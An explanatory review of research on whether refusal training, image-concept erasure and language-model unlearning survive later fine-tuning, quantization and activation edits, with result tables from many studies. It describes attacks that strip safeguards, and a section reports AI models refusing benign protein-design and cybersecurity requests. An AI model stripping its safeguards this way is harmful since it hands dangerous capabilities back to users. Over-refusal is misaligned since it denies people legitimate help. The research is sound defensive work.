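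The ranking was near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new sources, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation between the two kinds at the end of the request, and 46% just before the answer. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method, describing refusal as a routing step near the output that connects the model's recognition of harm to its reply. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is limited evidence that the fault lies near the output, because the final layer's activation almost completely determines the next word wherever the fault lies. The small amount of training needed to restore refusals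 is stronger evidence. Ten examples of refusals brought harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove refusals on purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

### Over-refusal: the cost to benign requests

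Refusal training can make neighbouring knowledge unavailable without removing it, because the model may refuse benign requests that resemble harmful ones. A person who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but the word "kill" may trigger a refusal. XSTest, the first benchmark for this problem, contains 250 safe prompts with such misleading cues.

Over-refusal remains a problem, although current models have nearly solved the older benchmarks for it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections in August 2026. The models declined few of the safe prompts in the classic over-refusal benchmarks, so those benchmarks are close to saturated.

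Over-refusal is still common in some specialist work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models benign protein-design tasks, such as designing a molecule that binds to a common human protein. They also wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. These are some of the refusal rates from May 2026, in percent.

| Model | Benign research tasks | Clearly harmful requests |
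|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Grok and Gemini refuse almost all the harmful requests and still accept nearly all the benign ones, so safety doesn't require heavy over-refusal, at least on this test. More refusal also doesn't always mean more protection. Opus 4.7 refused benign tasks more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused every clearly harmful request.

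These rates describe whole services, which may include filters outside the model. All the refusals by Anthropic's Claude models on the harmful requests came back as filtered content. A high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that safety fine-tuning is at fault.

Developers still face a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and answering benign ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more benign ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a single index in December that scores models on both kinds of request.

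### Where safety fine-tuning works well

Refusal training needs little data. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, 256 examples were enough to cut harmful answers to zero in both models before any further fine-tuning. MMLU scores fell by 2.2 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen. After 10,000 examples, Llama lost 5.6 points on MMLU and 9.7 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while Qwen lost only 0.5 and 2.8. Refusal training also has an advantage over unlearning because the model keeps its knowledge. A model that refuses to help engineer a pathogen can still use what it knows about virology to answer a student.

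The method suits developers who keep their models' weights private, because they can compensate for its fragility. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can add a few refusal examples afterwards and test the result before anyone uses it. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a harm detector built for the original model would keep working after benign fine-tuning, at least on familiar kinds of request. Developers can also add separate classifiers if they accept more over-refusal. Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and that its classifiers will still block some benign uses.

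A developer that runs the model itself can also monitor use and correct mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

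## Do erased image concepts come back when users fine-tune the model?

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight image model want to add something, such as their dog, a product or a drawing style. Such fine-tuning can bring back erased concepts even if none of the new pictures shows them, just as ordinary fine-tuning weakens the refusals of language models. How much of a concept comes back depends on the erasure method and on the concept.

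### Seven methods before and after fine-tuning

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this effect concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, cars, ships, birds and unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on pictures of the same general kind as the target, but without the target itself. For example, after erasing the 100 celebrities, they trained on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities.

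SDD and EraseDiff train the model away from the target, as ESD does, while SHS and SalUn first select the weights that matter most to the target and train those. The other two methods are UCE and MACE. The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which a recognition model detected the target, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
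|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

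Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the erasure of objects by ESD and EraseDiff. MACE lost much of its effect on celebrities but none on objects. UCE hardly changed on any task, although its test was harsher, since the researchers retrained all of its weights and used LoRA for the other methods. (SDD has no figure for unsafe content because erasing it left the model unable to draw anything.)

UCE's stability on unsafe content is weak evidence that its erasure lasts, however, because it had erased hardly any of that content. The test prompts had earlier produced flagged pictures at least 70% of the time, and the UCE model still produced them 64.9% of the time before any fine-tuning. SalUn's stability on objects and unsafe content is weak evidence for the same reason.

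Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning pictures as unrelated to the target, but portraits of other celebrities are closely related to portraits of the erased ones. The experiment shows that a concept can return after fine-tuning without pictures of it, but not that fine-tuning on any pictures would bring it back.

Much less fine-tuning can be enough to bring erased concepts back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, fine-tuning for 20 steps on 250 pictures raised recognition to 12%, and 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures raised it to 16%. ESD was the only one of the seven methods with which more came back when the developer had erased more concepts at once. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuning raised recognition of the celebrities erased by ESD from 29.1% to 92.9%, and of those erased by UCE from 0.2% to 0.4%.

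Fine-tuned models occasionally generate an erased concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. After MACE had erased cars and researchers had fine-tuned the model, the prompt "a photo of an airplane" produced a car. This happened in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method, and never for three of the methods.

### Why a durable erasure of golf balls may not last for nudity

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) controlled the fine-tuning pictures more tightly. They erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned on ten others in turn, with 50 pictures of each. For golf balls, the ten ranged from golf clubs to yoga mats and piano keyboards. Pictures of golf clubs tend to include golf balls, so they instructed the image generator to leave out the balls and discarded any picture in which a classifier still found one.

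Erased models still generated golf balls again after fine-tuning. A classifier recognised a golf ball in 98% of the original model's pictures. With ESD, the figure rose from 0% after erasure to 54% after fine-tuning on all ten concepts. It rose from 0% to 46% with SalUn, from 0% to 15% with MACE and from 1% to 11% with UCE. Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, did best, at only 4% after fine-tuning.

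But Receler did much worse on nudity. *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports that fine-tuning raised the share of pictures with nudity from 0% to 61% for Receler and from 16% to 70% for MACE. UCE also did worse on Van Gogh's style than on objects. The style still appeared in 31% of pictures before fine-tuning and 53% afterwards, whereas dogs rose only from 0% to 5%. A durability test on golf balls is therefore weak evidence about nudity, which developers of image models usually care more about erasing.

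Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a partial explanation. UCE edits only the cross-attention layers, which works well for a concept tied to particular words, such as a celebrity's name. Unsafe content is more abstract, and many different prompts can produce it.

### Why pictures of other things are enough

The same researchers tried to explain resurgence with a much simpler model, which estimates the noise in a picture by multiplying the noisy picture by one matrix, W. As in a real diffusion model, training minimises the average of ‖W xₜ − n‖², where xₜ is the noisy picture and n is the noise. The erased concept occupies a set of directions C, and a successful erasure leaves W with no output in those directions. Fine-tuning produces gradients along another set of directions, S. Their first result is a lower limit on the part of the gradient that falls within C:

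gradient within C ≥ 2 · √(1 − aₜ) · √γ.

Here aₜ sets how much of the image remains in the mixture at step t, and γ measures the overlap between S and C, from 0 if some direction in S is at right angles to C to 1 if S lies entirely within C. Whenever γ is above zero, fine-tuning pushes the weights back into the erased directions. Two sets of directions in a space with very many dimensions are unlikely to be exactly at right angles, so on this account some return of the erased concept is practically unavoidable.

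The second result concerns how far the weights then move:

weight change within C ≥ √(1 − aₜ) · √γ / (aₜ · λ + 1 − aₜ).

λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along any direction in C. (The paper's main statement of this limit is twice as large, but its proof supports only the version given here.) The denominator reflects the curvature of the training error. Where curvature is low, the error changes slowly as the weights move, so even a weak gradient can carry them a long way.

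Suppose pictures have only two coordinates and "cat" lies along the first, so C is the direction (1, 0). Fine-tuning produces gradients along (0.1, 0.995), almost at right angles to "cat". The overlap γ is 0.1² = 0.01. At aₜ = 0.75, the gradient along "cat" is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the fine-tuning pictures have a variance of 1 in the cat direction, the weights move by at least 0.05 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.05. If the variance is only 0.01, they move by at least 0.05 / 0.2575 = 0.19, nearly four times as far.

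These limits are loose. Training adds noise in every direction, so in this simple model the gradient along "cat" is 2 × 0.5 = 1, whatever the fine-tuning pictures contain. The mathematics is therefore better evidence that the concept's return is hard to avoid than that overlap controls the size of the return. It also describes only changes in the weights, and a change in the cat direction may not produce a recognisable cat. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to nonlinear models, which include every real image generator.

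Experiments on image classifiers give more direct evidence that erased material is still in the weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50% after unlearning and rose to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone. A model trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%. The recovered accuracy therefore could not have come from the retained pictures alone, so the information must have survived unlearning. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes the apparent success of many unlearning methods to a mismatch between a network's last-layer features and the classifier that uses them. Repairing such a mismatch should take far less training than learning the features again.

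### Retraining on the erased concept itself

UCE looks durable as long as the user trains on other things. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested retraining on pictures of the erased concept. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including a church, a parachute and a French horn, and retrained each edited model in two ways. The first was 500 steps of DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a model a subject from a few pictures. The second reversed ESD's training objective for about 200 steps. The figures are average recognition rates, in percent.

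| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

The researchers timed the retraining for one object, and neither method took more than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress a concept without removing it. Their results don't fully establish this, because fine-tuning on pictures of the target can also teach a model something new. They repeated the test on five artists' styles and measured how well the generated pictures matched a description of the style. The average score was 0.22 for the original model, 0.09 after ESD and 0.67 after DreamBooth. A score three times the original suggests that DreamBooth added to what the model had originally learned about the styles. Either way, if a developer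 releases the weights, a user can get the concept back within minutes.

### Erasures designed to survive fine-tuning

Standard erasure methods check only how the model behaves immediately after the edit. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, simulate later fine-tuning during the erasure itself. Their method, ResAlign, minimises

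H(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [H(θ′) − H(θ)].

H falls as the model gets worse at drawing the target, and R measures changes to ordinary pictures. θ denotes the weights the developer would release, and θ′ the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. The term in brackets penalises any ability to draw the target that the fine-tuning restores.

To minimise this, the program has to know how a change in θ affects θ′, and tracing that effect through every step of fine-tuning would take too much memory. ResAlign approximates θ′ as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying close to θ, namely the weights that minimise

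F(θ′) + ½ · ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

where F is the error on the fine-tuning pictures. For a single weight, if F has curvature h, a change of 1 in θ leaves a change of 1/(1 + h) in θ′. Fine-tuning therefore undoes 80% of an edit where h is 4, but only 1% where h is 0.01, and ResAlign can favour edits that will last. It varies the simulated datasets and fine-tuning methods so that the result doesn't depend on one kind of user.

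Meta-unlearning also simulates fine-tuning, but on the target itself. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, add a training term with two main effects. It shrinks the gradient for the target, which slows relearning. It also makes that gradient point partly against the gradient for related benign concepts, so that relearning the target damages them. For example, if the gradient for the target is (1, 0) and the gradient for a benign neighbour is (−0.5, 1), a step of 0.1 that reduces the error on the target raises the error on the neighbour by about 0.05. The researchers call this damage self-destruction and intend it to deter relearning.

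The protection was modest against the retraining it was designed to resist. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 97.2% of pictures for the test prompts. The table shows the percentage of pictures with nudity after 300 steps of fine-tuning on explicit or harmless pictures.

| Method | Before | After explicit pictures | After harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.3 | 34.5 | 14.8 |
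| ESD with meta-unlearning | 0 | 26.1 | 4.2 |
| SDD | 1.4 | 54.2 | 18.3 |
| SDD with meta-unlearning | 0 | 48.6 | 7.8 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.8 |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.4 | 25.4 | 4.2 |

Meta-unlearning helped much more against harmless fine-tuning: nudity stayed below 8% afterward in all three cases. General picture quality changed little, with FID rising from 16.0 to 17.0 for this version of ESD. The self-destruction was partly temporary. After one step of fine-tuning on explicit pictures, the prompt "woman" gave an image with no human features, but women began to reappear over the next 11 steps, though the images were of poor quality.

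*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that meta-unlearning takes about two hours on a graphics card with more than 40 GB of memory, compared with six minutes and 12 GB for its own method. This method records the directions each layer uses for retained concepts and makes every erasing update at right angles to them. It aims for zero overlap, in the terms of the linear model. The paper presents this as a guarantee that fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but the guarantee presumably holds only while a user's new pictures stay within the recorded directions.

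### SHACE: choosing which attention heads to edit

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li and colleagues proposed another method, SHACE, which chooses where in the attention layers to edit. Each attention layer has several heads that process the same input in parallel. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on five harmless subjects and found that some heads kept nearly the same output throughout. When they fine-tuned models with an erased concept, these stable heads also ended up with outputs closest to the original model's. Fine-tuning might therefore easily undo an erasure stored in these heads, so SHACE freezes the 30 most stable ones and makes its changes elsewhere. Otherwise, it trains towards the same kind of target as ESD.

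The team compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by fine-tuning each edited model with DreamBooth for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. The table shows how often, in percent, prompts produced the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Gun | Gun, adversarial prompts | Nudity | Nudity, adversarial prompts | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 44 → 50 | 76 → 91 | 2 → 8 |
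| UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 28 → 54 | 86 → 89 | 2 → 2 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 12 → 14 | 38 → 38 | 8 → 10 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 6 | 14 → 26 | 0 → 4 |

After fine-tuning, guns and nudity appeared least often in pictures from SHACE, while UCE did slightly better on Van Gogh. UCE's durability on celebrities didn't extend to nudity, where its rate nearly doubled. Fine-tuning on four photographs for 200 steps is a mild test, but guns appeared in only 8% of SHACE's pictures after 600 steps, and in 4% when the new subject was a person or a vase. Users could still teach the model their own subject, and its pictures of the dog resembled the photographs about as closely as an unedited model's did.

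The results give less support to the theory about stable heads. With no heads frozen, the rate of generated guns rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. Freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable kept it to 4%, so both choices worked at least as well as SHACE's on plain prompts. On adversarial prompts, the rate after fine-tuning was 16% for SHACE, 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, which raised the rates by similar amounts (6, 8 and 10 points). Freezing some heads clearly makes the erasure last longer, but the choice of heads seems to matter more for how thorough the erasure is at the start.

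Li and colleagues measured effects on other pictures using FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions. These scores would not show whether erasing guns had damaged similar objects, such as power drills or water pistols. Li and colleagues also state that SHACE, like other methods that edit weights, has no general guarantee against a user who trains on the erased concept itself.

### Results on newer image models

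All the percentages above for image generators come from Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 to 2.1, released in 2022. For SDXL, released in 2023, there are only example pictures, without rates. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it for 100 steps on explicit images, the versions edited with ESD and UCE drew nudity again and the meta-unlearned versions did not. The studies used newer generators only to make fine-tuning pictures. Gao and colleagues used FLUX.1, and George and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.

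Results on the old models may not transfer to newer ones. The set of stable heads depends on a model's architecture, so a developer using SHACE on a newer generator would have to identify those heads again and repeat the durability tests.

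## How much retraining brings an unlearned capability back?

Unlearned knowledge in a language model can return as fast as an erased concept in an image model, for three possible reasons. The edit may have only hidden the knowledge, which stayed in the weights until retraining made the model use it again. The edit may have removed some of the knowledge but left enough for the model to rebuild the rest. Or the model may have learned it afresh from the new data. No edit can prevent fresh learning, so a relearning test is most informative about an edit when the new data doesn't contain the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) includes this condition in its tests.

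### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used facts chosen so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help in guessing when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They unlearned all the facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on 628 of them (set T) and tested it on another 157 (set V). If accuracy on V rises, the answers must have come from the weights, because T doesn't contain them.

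They define full removal in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

This means the edited weights would be the same, apart from chance variation in training, if the true answer were 1949 instead of 1948. Retraining on T can only combine what is in the weights with what is in T, so if neither contains anything about Y, the retrained model can only guess.

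Deeb and Roger ran the test on four sets of questions. Three covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions split by subject, and 785 WMDP questions left after they removed any that overlapped. The fourth consisted of invented birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, each tuned to cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. Their main measure is

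recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates recovery because it also counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which restores 79% of the original model's margin over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there. The model still did well on the held-out years after retraining even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

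For the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient ascent and training on wrong answers were below 35%, and guessing alone gives at least 25%. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. These two methods may therefore have removed most of this information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so tests on freshly taught facts may overstate how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining. The result also depends on choosing the facts carefully. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information.

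An edit might hide each fact separately, in which case practice on T would not bring back V. To test for this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, compared with 82% on the others, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly fine-grained hiding, but a failure to recover facts doesn't prove that they are gone. The test also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide programming into two halves that have nothing in common.

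### How small a budget is enough

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods for unlearning WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 65 models at different stages of unlearning. They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways, five of which changed only the prompt and six of which changed the model's weights or activations. No retraining run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. The table shows the best model for six of the eight unlearning methods, with WMDP and MMLU scores in percent.

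| Method | WMDP after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best change to the model | MMLU | Conversation (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

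The best prompt attack on representation rerouting raised the score by two points, while changing the model raised it by 40. Testing only prompts would therefore make the method look almost perfect. The score recovered by more than 30 points for every method that left the model usable, including the two not shown. A single training step on 64 examples restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the most resistant, but its models had difficulty producing fluent text, so their resistance is of little practical value.

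Some of these runs used biology papers from the forget set, so new learning may account for part of the recovery. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises relearning tests for this and recommends adding as little new information to the model as possible. But one training step on 64 examples can hardly teach a model the answers to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions.

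*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines whether unlearning lasts longer than refusal training. It compares RMU, NPO and DPO-based refusal training on Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives the scores after each edit and after four attempts to recover the knowledge.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
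|---|---|---|---|
| After the edit | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| No training, directions removed from activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| No training, text added before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The retain-set examples, which Łucki and colleagues call unrelated to the target, also come from biology but exclude the hazardous material by design. Retraining on ten of them undid most of RMU's effect, and retraining on 1,000 undid all three edits completely. RMU was no more durable than refusal training in any of these tests. NPO was more durable, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. That damage alone probably doesn't explain its durability, because refusal training lowered the score by eight points and the model still recovered more of the capability.

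The speed of recovery depends on the set-up. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou also retrained edited versions of Zephyr-7B, using ten examples from the forget set. The score rose only to 48.4% for RMU and 54.5% for refusal training, compared with 64.6% for their unedited model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that modest retraining of Llama-3.1-8B restored 27 points for RMU and 30 for Adaptive RMU.

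In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning still consistently undoes the leading methods within dozens of steps. Developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a tenfold improvement in durability might barely inconvenience an attacker who already has suitable data.

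Skills can come back just as quickly. After Proud and Fram's single-layer edits, retraining on eight Perl programs restored at least half of the lost Perl ability. Eight programs seem far too few to teach a programming language, but the model could still have learned some Perl from them, so this experiment can't rule out new learning as firmly as the tests on independent facts do.

Proud and Fram also found that resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. They trained three models to keep refusing questions about invented films even when someone deletes the direction in their activations that controls refusal. After this deletion, these models still refused at least 89% of the questions, while three models with ordinary refusal training refused none. But eight steps of fine-tuning removed most refusals from all six models.

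### Recovery without any retraining

Some attacks recover knowledge without any training. Łucki and colleagues removed one direction from the activations at each layer of a model unlearned with RMU, and its multiple-choice score returned to 64.7%, the level of the original model. A few fixed directions can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the unlearned model must still have contained them. But a higher score doesn't always mean that the model is useful again. When text was added to the prompt instead, the text that restored the most accuracy did not necessarily restore the model's ability to hold a conversation.

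Changing the form of the question can also be enough to bring a capability back. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" A much smaller model then suggested candidate answers, for instance Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the edited models whether each candidate was correct and picked the one with the highest odds of "yes" over "no". When the right answer was among the candidates, this method found it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model.

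The result shows that the facts were still in the weights, but an attacker would have gained nothing by using the method here. Over all 159 questions, including those where the right answer was missing from the list, it succeeded 83.7% of the time, while taking the small model's most common suggestion would have succeeded 85.2% of the time. The method would be more useful when a small model can list possible answers but can't tell which is right.

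RMU gave a similar result, although it is supposed to disrupt the knowledge itself, not just the willingness to answer. In eight runs that edited a late layer, accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to between 47% and 60%, but ranking the candidates by the probability of "yes" still found the right answer every time. All eight edits also harmed other abilities by more than the limits on collateral damage allowed.

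### How rounding can undo an edit

Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers and then release it in a more compact format. One common choice is bf16, which uses 16 bits and keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Saving a weight in bf16 rounds it to the nearest value that the format can represent. A change Δw to a weight w₀ disappears if

|Δw| < ½ · step(w₀), where step(w₀) = 2^(⌊log₂|w₀|⌋ − 7).

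The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. For a weight of about 0.0123, log₂ is −6.3, which rounds down to −7, so the step is 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.000061. If the stored weight is 0.012329, the next value up is 0.012390. If unlearning raises the weight by 0.00001, about a sixth of a step, the saved weight rounds back to 0.012329 and the edit is lost. An increase of 0.0001 is 1.64 steps, which rounds to two, so the saved weight becomes 0.012451. In general, bf16 erases changes smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight.

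Saving a model in bf16 can make a gentle edit less effective after release than it looked during training. When Proud and Fram unlearned Perl with gradient ascent and with a variant of NPO, the edits made correct Perl code less probable. This drop in probability was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved bf16 copies than in the 32-bit models.

Rounding can also erase the recovery from light retraining. Proud and Fram retrained a model without Perl on 8 to 512 examples at five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. With eight examples and the lowest rate, rounding to 16 bits erased 82% of the regained performance (95% confidence interval 51% to 107%). At ten times that rate or more, nearly all of the measured recovery survived. An attacker can therefore avoid this loss by raising the learning rate, but a tester who tries only light retraining and checks the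 saved 16-bit copy may wrongly conclude that an edit is durable.

The 16-bit tests also changed the arithmetic used to run the models, so storage may not explain the whole difference. The number of weight changes erased by rounding also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. In eight models fine-tuned to stop refusing, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the weight changes, but the number of harmful requests each model answered, out of 200, rose by no more than four or fell by no more than eight. The safest approach is to test the exact file and settings that people will use.

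Stronger compression can undo much larger edits. Many users run language models with 4-bit weights to save memory, a form of compression called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the distance between neighbouring values as

step = largest absolute weight in the block / 2^(N − 1),

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits both values round to 0, so the compressed model is the same as if the edit had never happened. At 8 bits they round to 3.1 and 7.8, and most of the edit survives.

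Researchers fine-tuned language models on Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles and then unlearned that text with gradient ascent or NPO. With methods that also protected other knowledge, the models showed an average of 21% of the target knowledge before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits changed little. In a model that had unlearned the novels through NPO with a retain term, 4-bit compression raised a measure of how closely the model reproduced the original text from 0.4 to 66.0. A model never trained on the novels scored 14.3 before 4-bit compression and 13.6 afterwards. Compression adds no text, so the passages must have come from the edited weights.

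This makes the birthday result less reassuring. The models had learned the novels through fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's model had learned the birthdays, but gradient ascent with a retain term did not permanently remove the text.

Compression rounds the weights, which undoes small edits more easily than large ones, but large edits do more damage to the model's other capabilities. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate for unlearning and edited only the parts of the model most sensitive to the target. With NPO and a retain term, the model's reproduction score for the novels stayed at zero after 4-bit compression, but its score for related knowledge that should survive was 46.1, against 57.0 with the ordinary edit. With gradient ascent, accuracy on a test of truthful answers dropped from 35.1% to 0.2%.

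### When little of the knowledge returns

A weak recovery is harder to interpret than a strong one, because the edit may have removed the knowledge, hidden it better or damaged the whole model. In the TRIAGE experiments, some models regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. A model also has little to regain if the edit removed little. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* therefore takes methods with nearly equal accuracy before retraining and compares their accuracy on held-out facts afterwards.

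The best comparison for a retrained model is one that never learned the target. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this standard for benign fine-tuning, and attributes much of the target's return to new text with similar sentence structure. Text on another subject may therefore still be effective at restoring hidden knowledge. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers unlearned a tenth of a dataset, retrained the model on a tenth of the unlearned material and measured how easily the start of an answer produced the rest. A comparison model first trained only on the retained data scored low throughout retraining, so the retraining examples had not taught the other answers.

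NPO came closest to the comparison model in that test, and one version stayed close throughout. It was also more resistant in the tests by Łucki and colleagues, who see signs that it removes knowledge more deeply. But 1,000 harmless examples restored all the knowledge it had suppressed in their model, and compression brought back most of the Harry Potter text. NPO may remove part of the target or just hide it better, and these experiments don't show which.

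A reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's post about his results with Deeb, suggested that even if an edit removed everything about Harry Potter, the gap might have such a distinctive shape that a small amount of related text would let the model recover the rest. Roger replied that a gap this easy to fill would offer little security, since an attacker could exploit it too. The suggestion also can't explain the return of independent facts, because the shape of a gap in a model's knowledge of history wouldn't reveal the year a particular king took the throne unless that information was still there. It is more plausible for Perl, because a model might rebuild much of the language from what it still knows of Python and Bash.

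## Can a model be trained to resist retraining?

Several groups have tried to make language models resist retraining, as ResAlign and SHACE do for image models. Some simulate the retraining in advance, some scramble the model's internal representation of the target capability, and others look for weights that can change slightly without undoing the edit.

### Rehearsing the retraining

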